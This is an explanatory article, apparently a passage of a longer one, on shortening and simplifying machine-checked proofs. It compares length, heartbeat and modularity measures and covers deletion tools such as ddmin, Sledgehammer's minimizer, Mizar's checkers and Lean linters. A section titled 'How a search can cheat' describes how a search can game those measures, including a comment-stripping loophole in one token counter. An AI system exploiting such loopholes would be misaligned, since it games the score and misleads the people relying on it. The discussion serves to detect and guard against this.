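# Simplifying and shortening proofs and programs after they have been verified

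## What the checker guarantees and what search leaves unscored

Post-hoc simplification means rewriting a proof or program that a machine has already accepted, to make it shorter, clearer or easier to maintain while keeping it acceptable. Automated search has increased the need for this, because language models now write formal mathematical proofs that run to thousands of lines, and evolutionary systems write programs that no person planned. A checker accepts or rejects each proof by fixed rules, and an evaluator runs each program and scores its output. Length and clarity usually don't affect either result, so the search leaves them unscored.

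### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements in a language with an exact grammar. Each statement is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier statements. A computer can therefore verify the proof mechanically, which it cannot do for an ordinary textbook proof because the writer leaves many steps to the reader.

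Metamath, a proof language that Norman Megill created, stays very close to this definition. As its home page explains, Metamath proofs include every step, and each step only applies an axiom or an earlier theorem. The only operation is substitution. In Metamath's Proof Explorer, the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 contains the line (2 + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1)), which cites an earlier theorem that if A = B then (C F A) = (C F B). The line before it supplies 2 = (1 + 1). Substituting 2 for A, (1 + 1) for B, 2 for C and the plus sign for F turns the theorem's conclusion into the new line. A verifier makes the replacements, compares the strings of symbols and enforces a few restrictions on which replacements are legal. Raph Levien wrote one in about 300 lines of Python. The main database holds over 41,000 proofs, and five independently written verifiers routinely check it.

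Lean works at a greater distance from the axioms. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Lean's manual gives the aim as combining the trust that a small kernel provides with the convenience of automation. The kernel is Lean's checker. A proposition in Lean is a type, in roughly the programmer's sense, and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof comes down to checking that a term has the type it claims. People seldom write large terms by hand. They write tactics, which are commands that transform the remaining goals. The following toy example is a variant of one from Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, the paper on a theorem prover that ByteDance built:

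```
theorem toy : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  have first : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
    ring
  have second : 2 + (1 + 1) = 4 := by
    ring
  linarith [first, second]
```

Each `have` states an intermediate fact. The tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities, and `linarith` looks for a combination of known linear facts that proves the goal. Lean runs the tactics in order, and each adds a piece to a proof term. When no goal remains, Lean passes the finished term to the kernel, which checks it against the statement `2 + 2 = 4`. Lean's environment "stores no trace of a tactic", according to Brown CS 1715's *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, a university course file. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a tactic can be as complicated as its programmer likes, and even badly written, because the kernel must still accept whatever it produces.

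The same theorem has a one-word proof, `rfl`, which makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. The kernel accepts either proof. Lean's logic treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable, a principle called proof irrelevance. *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference, concludes from this that there is "no technical reason to prefer one proof term over another".

A search over programs uses an evaluator where a proof search uses the kernel. Suppose the task is to schedule jobs on a set of machines. The evaluator runs each candidate program on some test workloads, rejects any candidate that produces an illegal schedule, and returns the average finishing time as a score. The search keeps the candidates with the best scores and varies them. A good score is a weaker guarantee than a checked proof, because it covers only the inputs that the evaluator tried. A branch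 that never runs, or a constant left over from an abandoned idea, does not change the score.

### Why search returns long proofs

Chen and colleagues trained Seed-Prover with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward was 1 if the model proved the formal statement and 0 otherwise, so a forty-line proof and a four-thousand-line proof of the same theorem earned the same reward, and training did not favor the shorter one. A penalty did influence the form of the proofs by encouraging the model to state lemmas (auxiliary results) before it attempted the main theorem. The closest thing to a penalty on length was the cap on the model's output, which the team raised as training went on.

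Seed-Prover's way of working on a problem also adds material to the proof. *Aristotle* (2025), the paper on a rival prover, describes Seed-Prover as writing a whole proof and then refining it until Lean verifies it. In the lightest of its three settings, Seed-Prover refines each attempt up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages. A needless step that compiles raises no error, so nothing in this loop prompts the model to remove it.

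In its heaviest setting, the system first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and stores the proved ones in a pool. After some days the pool holds several thousand facts, and the model receives a few hundred of the top-ranked ones to finish the main proof. The ranking favors lemmas with longer proofs. The system discards lemmas with short proofs, presumably because it can easily prove them again.

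*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that provers trained with a correctness-only reward produce correct proofs that are convoluted, full of redundant steps, or dependent on powerful automation where a simple step would do. Redundant steps and detours don't lower the reward, since any proof that reaches the goal earns the same 1. A model is also more likely to succeed with a tactic that settles many kinds of goal than with the one exact lemma, whose name it would have to recall. Gu and colleagues attribute the faults to the reward. They did not train a second prover with a length penalty for comparison, so their explanation rests on how the reward works and what the proofs look like, but it is still fairly strong.

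Gu and colleagues' main example is Seed-Prover's Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The proof is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart. They count 36,478 tokens in it, using a Lean-specific tokenizer that ignores comments and line breaks. By comparison, the 75 machine-written proofs they took from PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, average 1,468 tokens. Seed-Prover needed its heavy setting to produce the IMO proof and finished it only after the contest deadline.

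Seed-Prover's other three Lean proofs from that contest have 16,377 tokens (Problem 3), 29,147 (Problem 4) and 8,658 (Problem 5). The medium setting solved only Problem 5. Problems 4 and 5 have the same rating on a scale of difficulty for human contestants, yet the Problem 4 proof, from the heavy setting, is more than three times as long. Four proofs are too few to show whether the extra search or the problem itself explains the difference, and Chen and colleagues warn that the human scale may not match difficulty in Lean.

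Some of the 16-fold difference in length is needed. A formal proof has to spell out things that an informal one leaves to the reader, so even the shortest possible Lean proof of Problem 1 would presumably be longer than the prose. Gu and colleagues' own system later removed a little under half of the Lean proof's tokens, so at least that much was unnecessary.

ByteDance's engineers evidently knew about the problem, because their Python interface to Lean includes a function that removes useless tactics and hypotheses from a finished proof. The paper doesn't report whether anyone ran it on the contest proofs. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the company's follow-up that December, adds a model that drafts sketches to connect natural-language proofs with Lean code.

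Gu and colleagues list three practical problems with excessively long proofs. People struggle to learn any mathematics from them, other models learn less well when trained on them, and Lean takes longer to compile them, which matters most when someone adds a proof to a large shared library.

### The task, and why a failed rewrite does no harm

Take a statement s and a proof p of it that the checker accepts. Choose a complexity measure L, which assigns a number to any proof. The task is then to find

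```
x* = arg min L(x)   over all x that the checker accepts as a proof of s
```

Gu and colleagues state the problem in this form and require only that L be deterministic and computable. The checker in *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026), a later system for the same job, takes the proof, the statement and the context, which the short formula leaves out. The context consists of the imported libraries and local definitions. A proof that Lean accepts in one context may fail in another, so the context has to stay fixed along with s.

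The original proof p is itself a candidate, so the result can never be worse than the starting point. Gu and colleagues build this into their scoring by counting any attempt that Lean rejects, or that is longer than p, as having the length of p. Say p has 1,000 tokens and a model makes three attempts: a valid proof of 700 tokens, a valid proof of 1,200, and a text that does not compile. The attempts score 700, 1,000 and 1,000, and the user keeps the first. The two failures only use some computing time. A rewriting method can therefore be quite unreliable and still be useful, as long as it succeeds now and then and there is enough computing time for the attempts.

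If L counts tokens, a shortest proof exists, since only finitely many texts are shorter than p. Trying them all is feasible only for tiny proofs. Practical methods find a shorter proof but don't show that it is the shortest.

This freedom to swap one proof for another does not extend to definitions or programs. The Lean Language Reference contrasts proofs with definitions, which must pick out the precise objects of interest, and with programs, which must return the intended results. If a rewrite changes a definition, every theorem that mentions it may state something different. Rewriting a program must preserve what it does, which is much harder to establish.

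So the argument holds only if s really stayed the same and the acceptance was genuine. After each rewrite, a person or a script has to confirm three things:

1. The statement is the same as before. This includes the definitions and notation that it uses, because the wording can stay identical while the meaning shifts underneath it.
2. The proof contains no placeholder. Lean users write `sorry` for a part that they have yet to prove. As Kyle Miller explains in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the public log of the Lean community's discussions, `sorry` works by invoking an axiom that can prove anything. Lean's editor shows its mark of success for a theorem even when an earlier result that it relies on contains a `sorry`.
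3. The proof uses no new axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem assumes, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard ones as harmless: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A placeholder shows up in the same list as `sorryAx`.

The axiom check matters especially for simplification, because one of the easiest ways to shorten a Lean proof is to replace an argument with a computation. The option `decide +native` does this with compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. The theorem then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Checking only that the file compiles doesn't reveal this dependency, but the theorem's list of axioms does. Up to version 4.28.0, such a proof showed the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`; since 4.29.0, each native computation adds its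 own axiom.

How strictly to check a rewrite depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For cases in between, it recommends `lean4checker`, which replays the stored proofs through the kernel. For high-risk cases it recommends `comparator`. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and `comparator` builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, replays the exported proof outside it, and confirms that the submitted statement matches the trusted one. In a 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute argued that a checking tool should not rely on `#print axioms` at all, because that command is user-interface code and may have bugs.

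Even the strictest of these procedures assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the checkers in use, and that the trusted file matches what its writer meant. The last assumption is the most likely to cause trouble in practice. If somebody mistranslated the theorem into Lean, simplification will produce a shorter proof of the wrong theorem.

### Shorter, faster to check, easier to follow

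People who want a simpler proof may want one that is shorter, one that Lean checks faster, or one that a person can follow more easily. These qualities often improve together, since deleting an unnecessary step helps with all three, but they can also conflict.

A shorter proof can take longer to run if one of its commands triggers a lot of work. Gu and colleagues found that most of the proofs they shortened also ran faster, but several became much slower, usually because a short brute-force tactic that goes through every case in a range had replaced a longer, more efficient argument.

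A shorter proof can also be harder to read. The Lean community calls shortening a working proof "golfing", and Miller, in another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), says that contributors to mathlib, Lean's main library, compress the proofs of simple lemmas mostly to signal that there is "no need to read this". That convention is sensible for a trivial lemma but would be a poor one for the main argument of a paper. In the toy example above, `rfl` is far shorter than the version with two intermediate facts, but only the longer version shows steps from 2 + 2 to 4.

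A proof can show every step and still be hard to understand. Anyone patient enough can confirm each line of a Metamath proof without knowing what the symbols mean. Metamath's own introduction warns that this differs from understanding the mathematics, and compares it to reading the source code of a large program, where each instruction makes sense but the whole may still be hard to grasp. Lean's tactic proofs, by contrast, omit most of the detail, so a reader without the software at hand has to guess what each command did to the goal.

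A computer can count tokens and measure running time, but it has no comparable way to calculate how well a person will follow a proof, so automatic methods use proxies for readability. Ahuja and colleagues say that their three measures are proxies that no reviewers have validated, and that a better score does not establish that a library's maintainers would prefer the new proof.

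## Choosing what to improve and how to measure it

An automatic simplifier keeps whichever accepted rewrite scores best, so the choice of measure determines what kind of proof it produces. Researchers have scored Lean rewrites by the number of tokens, tactics, named theorems and intermediate lemmas they contain, and by the amount of computation or time Lean needs to process them. All of these are easy to compute, but a rewrite that scores very well on one can score badly on another.

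### Length in tokens and in tactics

Gu and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the tokens after the theorem's statement, excluding comments. A run of letters, digits, dots, underscores and apostrophes is one token, so `h` and `Nat.strong_induction_on` each count as one. Every other symbol is a separate token, except that combinations such as `:=` and `<;>` count as one. The toy proof of 2 + 2 = 4 with two intermediate facts has 32 tokens, and `rfl` has one.

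A name's length doesn't affect the token count, so a search gains nothing by replacing a descriptive name with a single letter. It gains nothing by choosing a good name either, and comments aren't counted, so the measure ignores two of the most obvious aids to a reader. Stating an intermediate fact does add tokens. In the toy proof, the line `have first : 1 + 1 = 2 := by` uses ten tokens, and the proof of that fact uses one. A search for fewer tokens therefore tends to remove the statements that help a reader follow the argument's progress.

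Ahuja and colleagues also report length, but they count tactics. The toy proof has five: two `have`, two `ring` and a `linarith`. Each tactic counts as one regardless of how much text it contains, so shortening a tactic's list of hints does not change the count. In one example from Gu and colleagues, an inequality from the 1983 IMO, simplification cuts the hints given to `nlinarith` (a tactic for nonlinear inequalities) from 18 to six, and the running time falls from 5.57 seconds to 1.20.

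### Named theorems and spawned goals

Ahuja and colleagues have two further measures, both of a proof's structure. One is the number of different outside theorems the proof names, where fewer is better. Heather Macbeth of Imperial College London suggested this measure. The reasoning is that people then have fewer names to remember and the proof is easier to maintain.

The count covers only names that appear in the text. The tactic `simp` rewrites a goal using many library facts, and `omega` proves statements of integer arithmetic. Either may rely on many theorems that don't appear in the proof. In one example from the paper, the original proof uses several small logical facts by name, including `and_comm` and `exists_imp`. The rewritten proof replaces those names with two automatic tactics. Lean presumably still uses much the same facts, but a reader can no longer see which ones.

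*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a general-purpose language model retrieved advice on how to rewrite a proof. After shortening, 64% of the paper's PutnamBench proofs had fewer dependencies and about 15% had more. Lu, Kong and colleagues conclude that the system found simpler arguments rather than just handing the work to heavy library lemmas. That's plausible for many of the proofs. But if their count leaves out what automatic tactics use internally, it would also fall when a tactic like `simp` replaced a named lemma.

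The other structural measure is modularity, where more is better. A tactic usually replaces a goal with smaller ones. For instance, Lean can split the goal "A and B" into A and B. These are parts of the original goal, so they don't count towards modularity. A `have` adds an extra goal that the writer has chosen to prove and use later, which Ahuja and colleagues call a spawned goal. Their modularity score is the number of effective spawned goals, meaning those that pass a set of tests for whether the extra lemma contributes to the proof.

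Modularity conflicts with brevity because every new lemma adds tokens and tactics. Modularity scores also don't measure whether a lemma states an idea worth isolating. None of these measures estimates how many facts a reader must hold in mind at once.

### Heartbeats and compile time

Compile time is the time, in seconds, that Lean takes to process a proof. Gu et al. and Lu et al. both exclude the time spent importing libraries, because it depends mostly on what the computer has cached. The remaining time still varies between machines and between runs, so Lu et al. compiled each competition proof five times and took the mean.

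Timing works well when each proof has its own file. In a large research project, Lean processes a proof along with imports and neighboring declarations, and Lu and colleagues found no stable way to measure the time spent on one theorem. For such projects, they counted heartbeats, Lean's deterministic unit of computing work. The command `#count_heartbeats` gives the count for a single theorem after the user turns off Lean's parallel processing. Other work on the machine doesn't distort the count, so a search can score many candidates at the same time.

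### When the shorter proof is slower

A problem from a 2001 American school competition shows how length and time come apart. Four natural numbers satisfy

```
ab + a + b = 524
bc + b + c = 146
cd + c + d = 104
```

and their product is 8!. The task is to show that a − d = 10. A person would add 1 to both sides of each equation and factor, which gives (a+1)(b+1) = 525, (b+1)(c+1) = 147 and (c+1)(d+1) = 105. From there it's possible to work out that b = 20, a = 24, c = 6 and d = 14.

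Lu and colleagues give two Lean proofs of this. One follows the factoring argument and takes over 130 lines. The other takes only a few lines. It shows that b is at most 525, then splits the problem into one case for each possible value of b and runs two slow tactics on every case. The long proof compiles more than 20 times faster, and it is arguably the only one that helps a reader understand why the answer is 10.

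Deleting a single step can have the same effect. In one theorem from Gu and colleagues, two positive numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, and the goal is to prove that m + n is at least 72. The original proof assumes the opposite, which makes both numbers at most 71, and goes through the 71 values of m. It first tries `omega` on each value, which settles 69 of them immediately, and goes through the values of n only for the other two. The shortened proof omits the `omega` step, which is logically unnecessary, so it searches all 71 × 71 = 5,041 pairs. It takes 74.63 seconds to compile, compared with 4.87 for the original.

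To see how often this happens, Lu and colleagues timed several sets of rewrites of the same 194 machine-written proofs from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. The table gives the mean reduction in tokens and in compile time. A negative figure for compile time means that the proofs became slower on average, each compared with its own original.

| Rewrites of the 194 proofs | Length reduction | Relative time reduction | Seconds saved per proof |
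|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Refactor, no advice | 83.44% | 26.56% | 3.02 |
| Lean Refactor, random advice | 83.72% | 28.42% | 3.11 |
| Lean Refactor, advice chosen for length | 88.40% | −103.98% | 1.46 |
| Lean Refactor, advice chosen for time | – | 30.17% | 3.14 |
| ProofOptimizer, selected for length | 87.90% | −12.89% | 0.97 |

The two sets with the greatest length reduction are also the two where time increased on average. Advice chosen for length removed about five more percentage points of text than random advice did, but the mean relative change in time was a 104% increase instead of a 28% saving. Most of the shortening therefore came with a saving in time, and the slowdown came with the last few percentage points.

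Choosing advice for its effect on compile time fixed this, but did only slightly better than random advice. Most of the benefit on this benchmark came from optimizing less aggressively for length. On PutnamBench, the two goals barely conflict. Advice chosen for length cut compile time by 37%, and advice chosen for time cut it by 43%.

Gu and colleagues tested the same conflict by changing only the rule for selecting a winner. They ran their trained model again on the miniF2F proofs and kept the candidates with the fewest heartbeats instead of the fewest tokens. Of the 194 proofs, the number that ran more than 10% faster than the original rose from 114 to 138, and the number that ran more than 50% faster rose from 56 to 81. The short but slow proofs disappeared from the results. The average proof was modestly longer, at 96 tokens compared with 75 under the length rule, but still much shorter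 than the original average of 334.

A selected proof is guaranteed to be no worse than the original only on the measure used to select it, and it can be much worse on any other measure.

Gu and colleagues say proof length and heartbeats are generally correlated, while Lu and colleagues call the correlation between length and compile time weak. Both descriptions fit the examples, since a few brute-force proofs go against the trend by a very large factor.

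### What an average can hide

The proofs in the third row of the table saved an average of 1.46 seconds each, yet on average they took about twice as long relative to their original times. If one proof falls from 20 seconds to 10 and another rises from 1 second to 5, they save an average of 3 seconds, but their relative reductions are 50% and −400%, which average to −175%. A relative reduction can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit, so a few quick proofs that slow down badly can outweigh all the others. Lu and colleagues say that a few proofs account for the negative figure on miniF2F. They report the same pattern for heartbeats in PhysLean, a library of formalized physics, where rewriting for length saved work in total but gave a mean relative reduction of −22%.

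Length reductions need similar care. Suppose a system shortens one proof from 100 tokens to 10 and another from 1,000 to 900. The mean reduction is 50% (90% for the first proof and 10% for the second), but the total length falls by only 17%, from 1,100 tokens to 910. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the mean gives each proof equal weight, while the total weights proofs by their original length.

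In practice, the mean reduction per proof is larger than the reduction in total length because long proofs are harder to shorten. Gu and colleagues report a mean reduction of 87.9% on miniF2F, while the average length fell from 334 tokens to 75, a 78% cut in the total. On PutnamBench, where the proofs are longer, the mean reduction is 57.2% and the total fell by 45%. The total is more useful to someone who has to store or read a whole collection, while the per-proof mean is a better guide to how much a single proof of typical length will shrink.

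Ahuja and colleagues average another quantity, the number of tactics removed per theorem. Their trained model averages 0.330, including the many theorems it failed to improve. This number can't meaningfully be compared with a percentage of tokens, even though both papers call the quantity length.

### How a search can cheat

A search that keeps the best-scoring of hundreds of candidates will do so even when that candidate improves the score in a useless way. A brute-force tactic that lowers the token count is a mild example. If the count covers only the theorem's own proof, moving half of the argument into a helper lemma elsewhere in the file also lowers it. Packing the whole argument into one enormous term after `exact` lowers the tactic count. Proving a library lemma again on the spot reduces the number of named theorems, but it duplicates the library and makes the proof longer. And since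 compile time leaves out imports, moving a slow lemma into an imported file removes it from the measurement.

The token counter also has a loophole in the code that Gu and colleagues print. Its rule for removing block comments deletes everything from the first opening mark to the last closing mark, so a proof with one such comment at the start and another at the end would be counted as almost empty. There is no sign that their model exploited this, but it would be worth fixing before anyone trains a model to optimize that score.

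Modularity is the easiest to inflate, because it rewards additions, and a model could simply insert pointless lemmas. Ahuja and colleagues expected this and built in several tests:

- A spawned goal doesn't count if it repeats an earlier one. The program compares goals after putting them in a standard form, so renaming a variable or reordering parameters does not make a goal new.
- It doesn't count if it merely restates the goal that it is supposed to help with, for example with an extra "for all" in front.
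- Its proof must have more than two steps. The two facts in the toy proof each take a single `ring`, so that proof has a modularity of zero, although those facts are the only explanation it offers.
- Something must use it. The program starts with the lemmas that the main argument uses, adds the lemmas that those use, and repeats this until it finds no more. A chain of lemmas that leads nowhere scores nothing.

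These tests remove the crudest padding, but some can still get through, as the paper's own example shows. The example proves that one system of modal logic is at most as strong as another, and it has two effective spawned goals. One is the real content, that the axioms of the first system are included in those of the second. The other is that this inclusion would be enough, and its proof applies a library lemma that already covers the general case. The human-written proof of a similar theorem about two other systems simply cites the lemma, in one line.

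Ahuja and colleagues chose their three measures with experts in formal mathematics, but they present them only as proxies. They acknowledge that debatable lemmas can pass the tests.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

Heartbeats are the best measure of checking speed during the search, and seconds are the best final test when measured on the kind of machine that will run the proofs. Results should include the total time saved and the number of proofs that slowed down, because the mean relative change alone can be misleading.

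Token count is a good measure of length for proofs used as training data, since a model has to process and produce every token. Gu and colleagues trained one model on a set of machine-written proofs averaging 147 tokens, and another on shortened proofs of the same problems, averaging 85. The model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. The difference is small and they call the experiment preliminary, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

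Library upkeep is harder to measure with a single number. The number of theorems a proof names is relevant, because a later version of the library may rename or change any of them. This count matters more for research proofs, which have about 35 to 41 dependencies each in the four projects that Lu and colleagues examined, than for miniF2F proofs, which have fewer than three. A more direct test is to compile the proofs with later releases and count how many still work. Lu and colleagues took proofs that worked with Lean 4.19 and tried them with Lean 4.29. On miniF2F, 166 of their 194 shortened proofs still compiled, compared with 140 of the originals. On PutnamBench, the originals did better, with 52 of 75 still compiling, compared with 43 of the shortened proofs. Shortening a proof evidently does not always make it more likely to work with later releases, so it is worth testing this directly.

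When the goal is a more readable proof, token count is a useful measure at the start, because most of what is removed is redundant. It becomes a poor guide once the search starts replacing arguments with brute force. One sensible precaution is to accept a shorter proof only if it needs no more heartbeats than the original, which would have excluded the few-line proof of the competition problem above. Another is to check that the rewrite keeps all the effective spawned goals, though this protects only lemmas with proofs of more than two steps. Neither check shows whether the remaining steps make sense to a person, so somebody still has to read the result.

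## Deleting steps and facts that are not needed

The easiest way to simplify an accepted proof is to delete something, run the checker again, and keep the deletion if the proof still passes. This requires neither a language model nor an understanding of the argument. The only decisions are what to try deleting and in what order.

### Delta debugging

Software testers worked out a good order for trying deletions in a related problem. In July 1999, engineers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports to simplify by finding the small part of each test case that caused the failure. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) automated the job with an algorithm called `ddmin`, part of a method called delta debugging. The algorithm can be used on a proof if the test case is replaced with a list of steps or cited facts, and "the program still fails" is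 replaced with "the checker still accepts the proof". It also works on evolved programs, with an evaluator instead of a checker.

The algorithm cuts the list into blocks, starting with two, and then follows these rules:

1. Test each block alone. If one passes, keep only that block, cut it in two and start again.
2. If none passes, test the list with one block left out, for each block in turn. If a test passes, discard the block that it left out and carry on with the remaining blocks.
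3. If that fails too, double the number of blocks, up to one item per block, and go back to the first rule. Stop if every block already holds a single item.

Suppose a proof cites eight facts, and the checker accepts it whenever facts 3 and 6 are both on the list. The table leaves out repeated tests.

| Checks | Lists tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1234, 5678 | Both fail, so cut into four blocks |
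| 3–6 | 12, 34, 56, 78 | All fail, so try leaving out one block |
| 7 | 345678 | Passes, so discard 1 and 2 |
| 8–9 | 3478, 3456 | The second passes, so discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | All fail |
| 14–15 | 456, 356 | The second passes, so discard 4 |
| 16 | 36 | Passes, so discard 5 |

Facts 3 and 6 have already failed on their own, so the algorithm stops after 16 checks. If the two essential facts had been 7 and 8, it would have found them in six checks, because they are in the same half of the list and the same quarter. The simplest method, leaving out one fact at a time, takes eight checks in either case, so `ddmin` can easily need more checks than it does on a list this short.

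Delta debugging works much better on long lists in which almost every item is unnecessary. Hildebrandt and Zeller prove that if only one item is needed, and every list containing it passes the test, the algorithm needs at most 2 log₂ n tests for n items, or about 20 for a thousand items. The worst case is n² + 3n tests, which is 88 for eight items and about a million for a thousand. The algorithm is therefore poorly suited to proofs in which most steps are needed.

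### Why the result may not be the shortest

`ddmin` stops only when each block is a single item and leaving out any one item has failed. Hildebrandt and Zeller call such a result 1-minimal. To rule out every smaller selection from eight items, one would have to test 254 selections (all except the full list and the empty one).

A 1-minimal proof may still contain pairs of steps that can be removed together. Suppose one step rewrites a as b and the next rewrites b back as a. Deleting only one of them makes the proof fail because the later steps no longer fit the goal, but the proof still passes if both are deleted. `ddmin` removes the pair if both steps fall in the same block, but it can't once it is testing single steps.

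The order of deletion also matters. Suppose fact A proves the goal alone, while B and C prove it only together. If the search deletes A first, it must then keep both B and C, so the result has two facts when one would have been enough.

A 1-minimal result may not help a reader much. In Hildebrandt and Zeller's example, their algorithm deleted characters from a 755-character C program that crashed the GCC compiler until no single character could be removed without losing the crash. After a little over 700 tests, 77 characters were left. The algorithm had removed all the optional spaces and shortened a function's name from `mult` to `t`. That is fine for finding a compiler bug, but for a proof it is better to delete whole steps or facts.

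### Trimming a list of facts in Isabelle

Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a tool called Sledgehammer that sends a goal and a selection of library facts to external automatic provers. If one of them succeeds, Isabelle tries to rebuild the proof from the facts that prover used, often with a built-in prover called Metis. A short list of facts makes the proof easier to rebuild and shortens the resulting line in the finished text.

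Sledgehammer's minimizer first runs the prover on the whole list of facts and drops every fact that the prover does not report using. If fewer than 20 remain, it reruns the prover with one fact left out at a time. Each successful run can remove several facts, because the minimizer again drops whatever the prover didn't use. This description is based on a version of Meyer and Blanchette's source code (*HOL/Tools/Sledgehammer/sledgehammer_minimize.ML*) from about 2013, and later releases may differ.

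When there are 20 or more facts, the minimizer splits the list in half and tries each half. If neither is enough, it trims the first half while keeping the second intact, then trims the second while keeping what is left of the first. On the list of eight facts above, this would take eight checks, even if the prover did not report which facts it had used. According to a comment in the code, leaving out one fact at a time usually works better than splitting when more than 60% of the facts are necessary.

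Speed also affects which facts are kept. After each successful run, the time limit for the next run becomes the time that run took plus 200 milliseconds, unless the old limit was already lower. If the proof would work without some fact but take much longer, the run times out and the fact stays. The final list may therefore include facts that are not logically necessary, but the rule guards against slowdowns like the one that deleting `omega` caused in the greatest-common-divisor proof.

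Sledgehammer can also minimize a proof's list of facts automatically. It does so for any list of at least 20 facts, and for shorter lists when the estimated time for the extra runs is at most five seconds.

### Mizar's tools for irrelevant premises and inferences

Mizar is an older proof system whose language resembles textbook prose. Each statement in a Mizar proof can cite its reasons after the word `by`, or refer to the previous statement with `then`. *Mizar in a Nutshell* (Grabowski, 2010) describes several programs that come with Mizar and search for material to delete.

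`Relprem` flags references that a step does not need. Grabowski calls this the least problematic and most popular of the checks. `Relinfer` flags whole inferences that the author could skip by citing their reasons directly in the next step. `Reliters` does the same for intermediate terms in a chain of equalities, and `Trivdemo` finds nested proofs that could be replaced by a single line of references. `Chklab` and `Inacc` then find labels and passages that nothing refers to. This order makes sense because one deletion often makes another possible, as when removing a reference flagged by `Relprem` leaves a fact that may no longer be used.

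Authors can't simply delete everything that the programs flag. Grabowski gives this example:

```
A1: X <> {}; then
X <> {} by A1;
```

The second line refers to the first twice, once with `then` and once by its label. `Relprem` flags both references because either one is enough, but the step fails if both are removed. In December 2007, a user with this kind of problem wrote to the Mizar mailing list, and Naumowicz replied that such warnings are quite typical. He advised authors to fix one step at a time when `Relinfer` flags several consecutive steps, and to run the verifier after each fix.

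Deleting a premise and deleting an inference have different effects on a reader. An irrelevant premise is a distraction, and removing it makes the step clearer. An irrelevant inference may be an idea that the reader needs. These lines are adapted from another of Grabowski's examples:

```
assume A1: x = y;
assume A2: y = z;
assume A3: z = w;
A4: x = z by A1, A2;
x = w by A3, A4;
```

`Relinfer` flags the use of A4 in the last line because `x = w by A1, A2, A3` is enough. This change removes a line from the proof but gives the last step a longer list of reasons. Grabowski warns that any justification can turn into a long list of labels this way, with none of the main steps left to guide a reader. On the mailing list, Alama called `Relprem`, `Trivdemo` and `Inacc` great tools but thought that ignoring `Relinfer` was sometimes right.

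The saving in length is small in any case. The Mizar team once removed every inference that `Relinfer` flagged in the Mizar library. Kornilowicz reports in *relinfer*, a message to the same list, that clearing the 39,315 warnings cut 696,320 bytes from the library's 58.7 million, or 1.2%. The saving is only about 18 bytes per warning, presumably because the reasons for a removed inference must be cited somewhere else.

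Deletion can also slow the checker down. Andrzej, another participant in the 2007 discussion, said that removing a premise flagged by `Relprem` can multiply an article's processing time by ten or more, usually because of one or two inferences. He considered this a good reason to keep the premise. The Mizar team had programs that removed flagged items automatically, but he wanted authors to make the corrections by hand because he hoped they would find better arguments that way.

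### Lean's linters

A linter flags suspect or needless code by fixed rules. In March 2024 Testa (2024), in *pointless tactic linter*, proposed one for Lean that compares the goals before and after each tactic and warns if nothing has changed. One of his examples uses `skip`, a tactic that does nothing:

```
-- before
example : True := by
  skip
  exact .intro

-- after
example : True := by
  exact .intro
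```

The linter's message for the first version is "'skip' tactic does nothing". Testa found unused tactics in over 100 files of mathlib, a library that people write and review, so steps that do nothing are not limited to machine-written proofs. In his measurement, the linter slowed the build by 8.5%.

A related linter catches tactics that never run. In `trivial <;> done`, Lean applies `done` to every goal that `trivial` leaves, but `trivial` leaves none. According to Lean's documentation, any text could replace `done` without causing an error. Tactics often stop running when an improved version of `simp` closes a goal that the next tactic used to close.

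Neither linter tries the proof without the suspect step, so both take little compute but miss many unneeded steps. They don't flag a pair of rewrites that cancel each other out, because each rewrite changes the goal. They also don't flag an intermediate fact that nothing uses, because `have` adds it to the facts available for proving the goal, which counts as a change.

Lean's `unusedHavesSuffices` linter checks for unused facts by searching finished proofs for `have` and `suffices` steps that nothing refers to. Lean's general linter for unused variables is little help here because it ignores local variables in tactic proofs by default. According to the documentation of the *Unused variable Linter*, it ignores them because a tactic can use a variable without naming it. For instance, `assumption` searches everything available for something that fits the goal.

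Automation can hide unneeded facts from any linter that looks for references to them. In *unused argument linter*, Gouëzel (2025) describes reviewing a mathlib contribution with an assumption that the proof never mentioned, and being surprised that no linter had flagged it. Other contributors suspected that a tactic such as `simp` or `grind` had used the assumption without needing it.

The toy proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has a similar flaw. Its last line is `linarith [first, second]`, so both intermediate facts count as used, but `linarith` should be able to prove the goal without them. Deleting and rechecking would show this, as long as the names in the brackets were deleted before the facts themselves. The remaining proof would be the single word `linarith`, which doesn't explain the sum.

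Even the linter for unused tactics can remove something useful to a reader. Arnez (2025), in *unused tactic linter for `show`*, raised a case like this one:

```
example (x y z : Nat) : x + y + z = x + (z + y) := by
  rw [Nat.add_assoc]
  show x + (y + z) = x + (z + y)
  rw [Nat.add_comm y]
```

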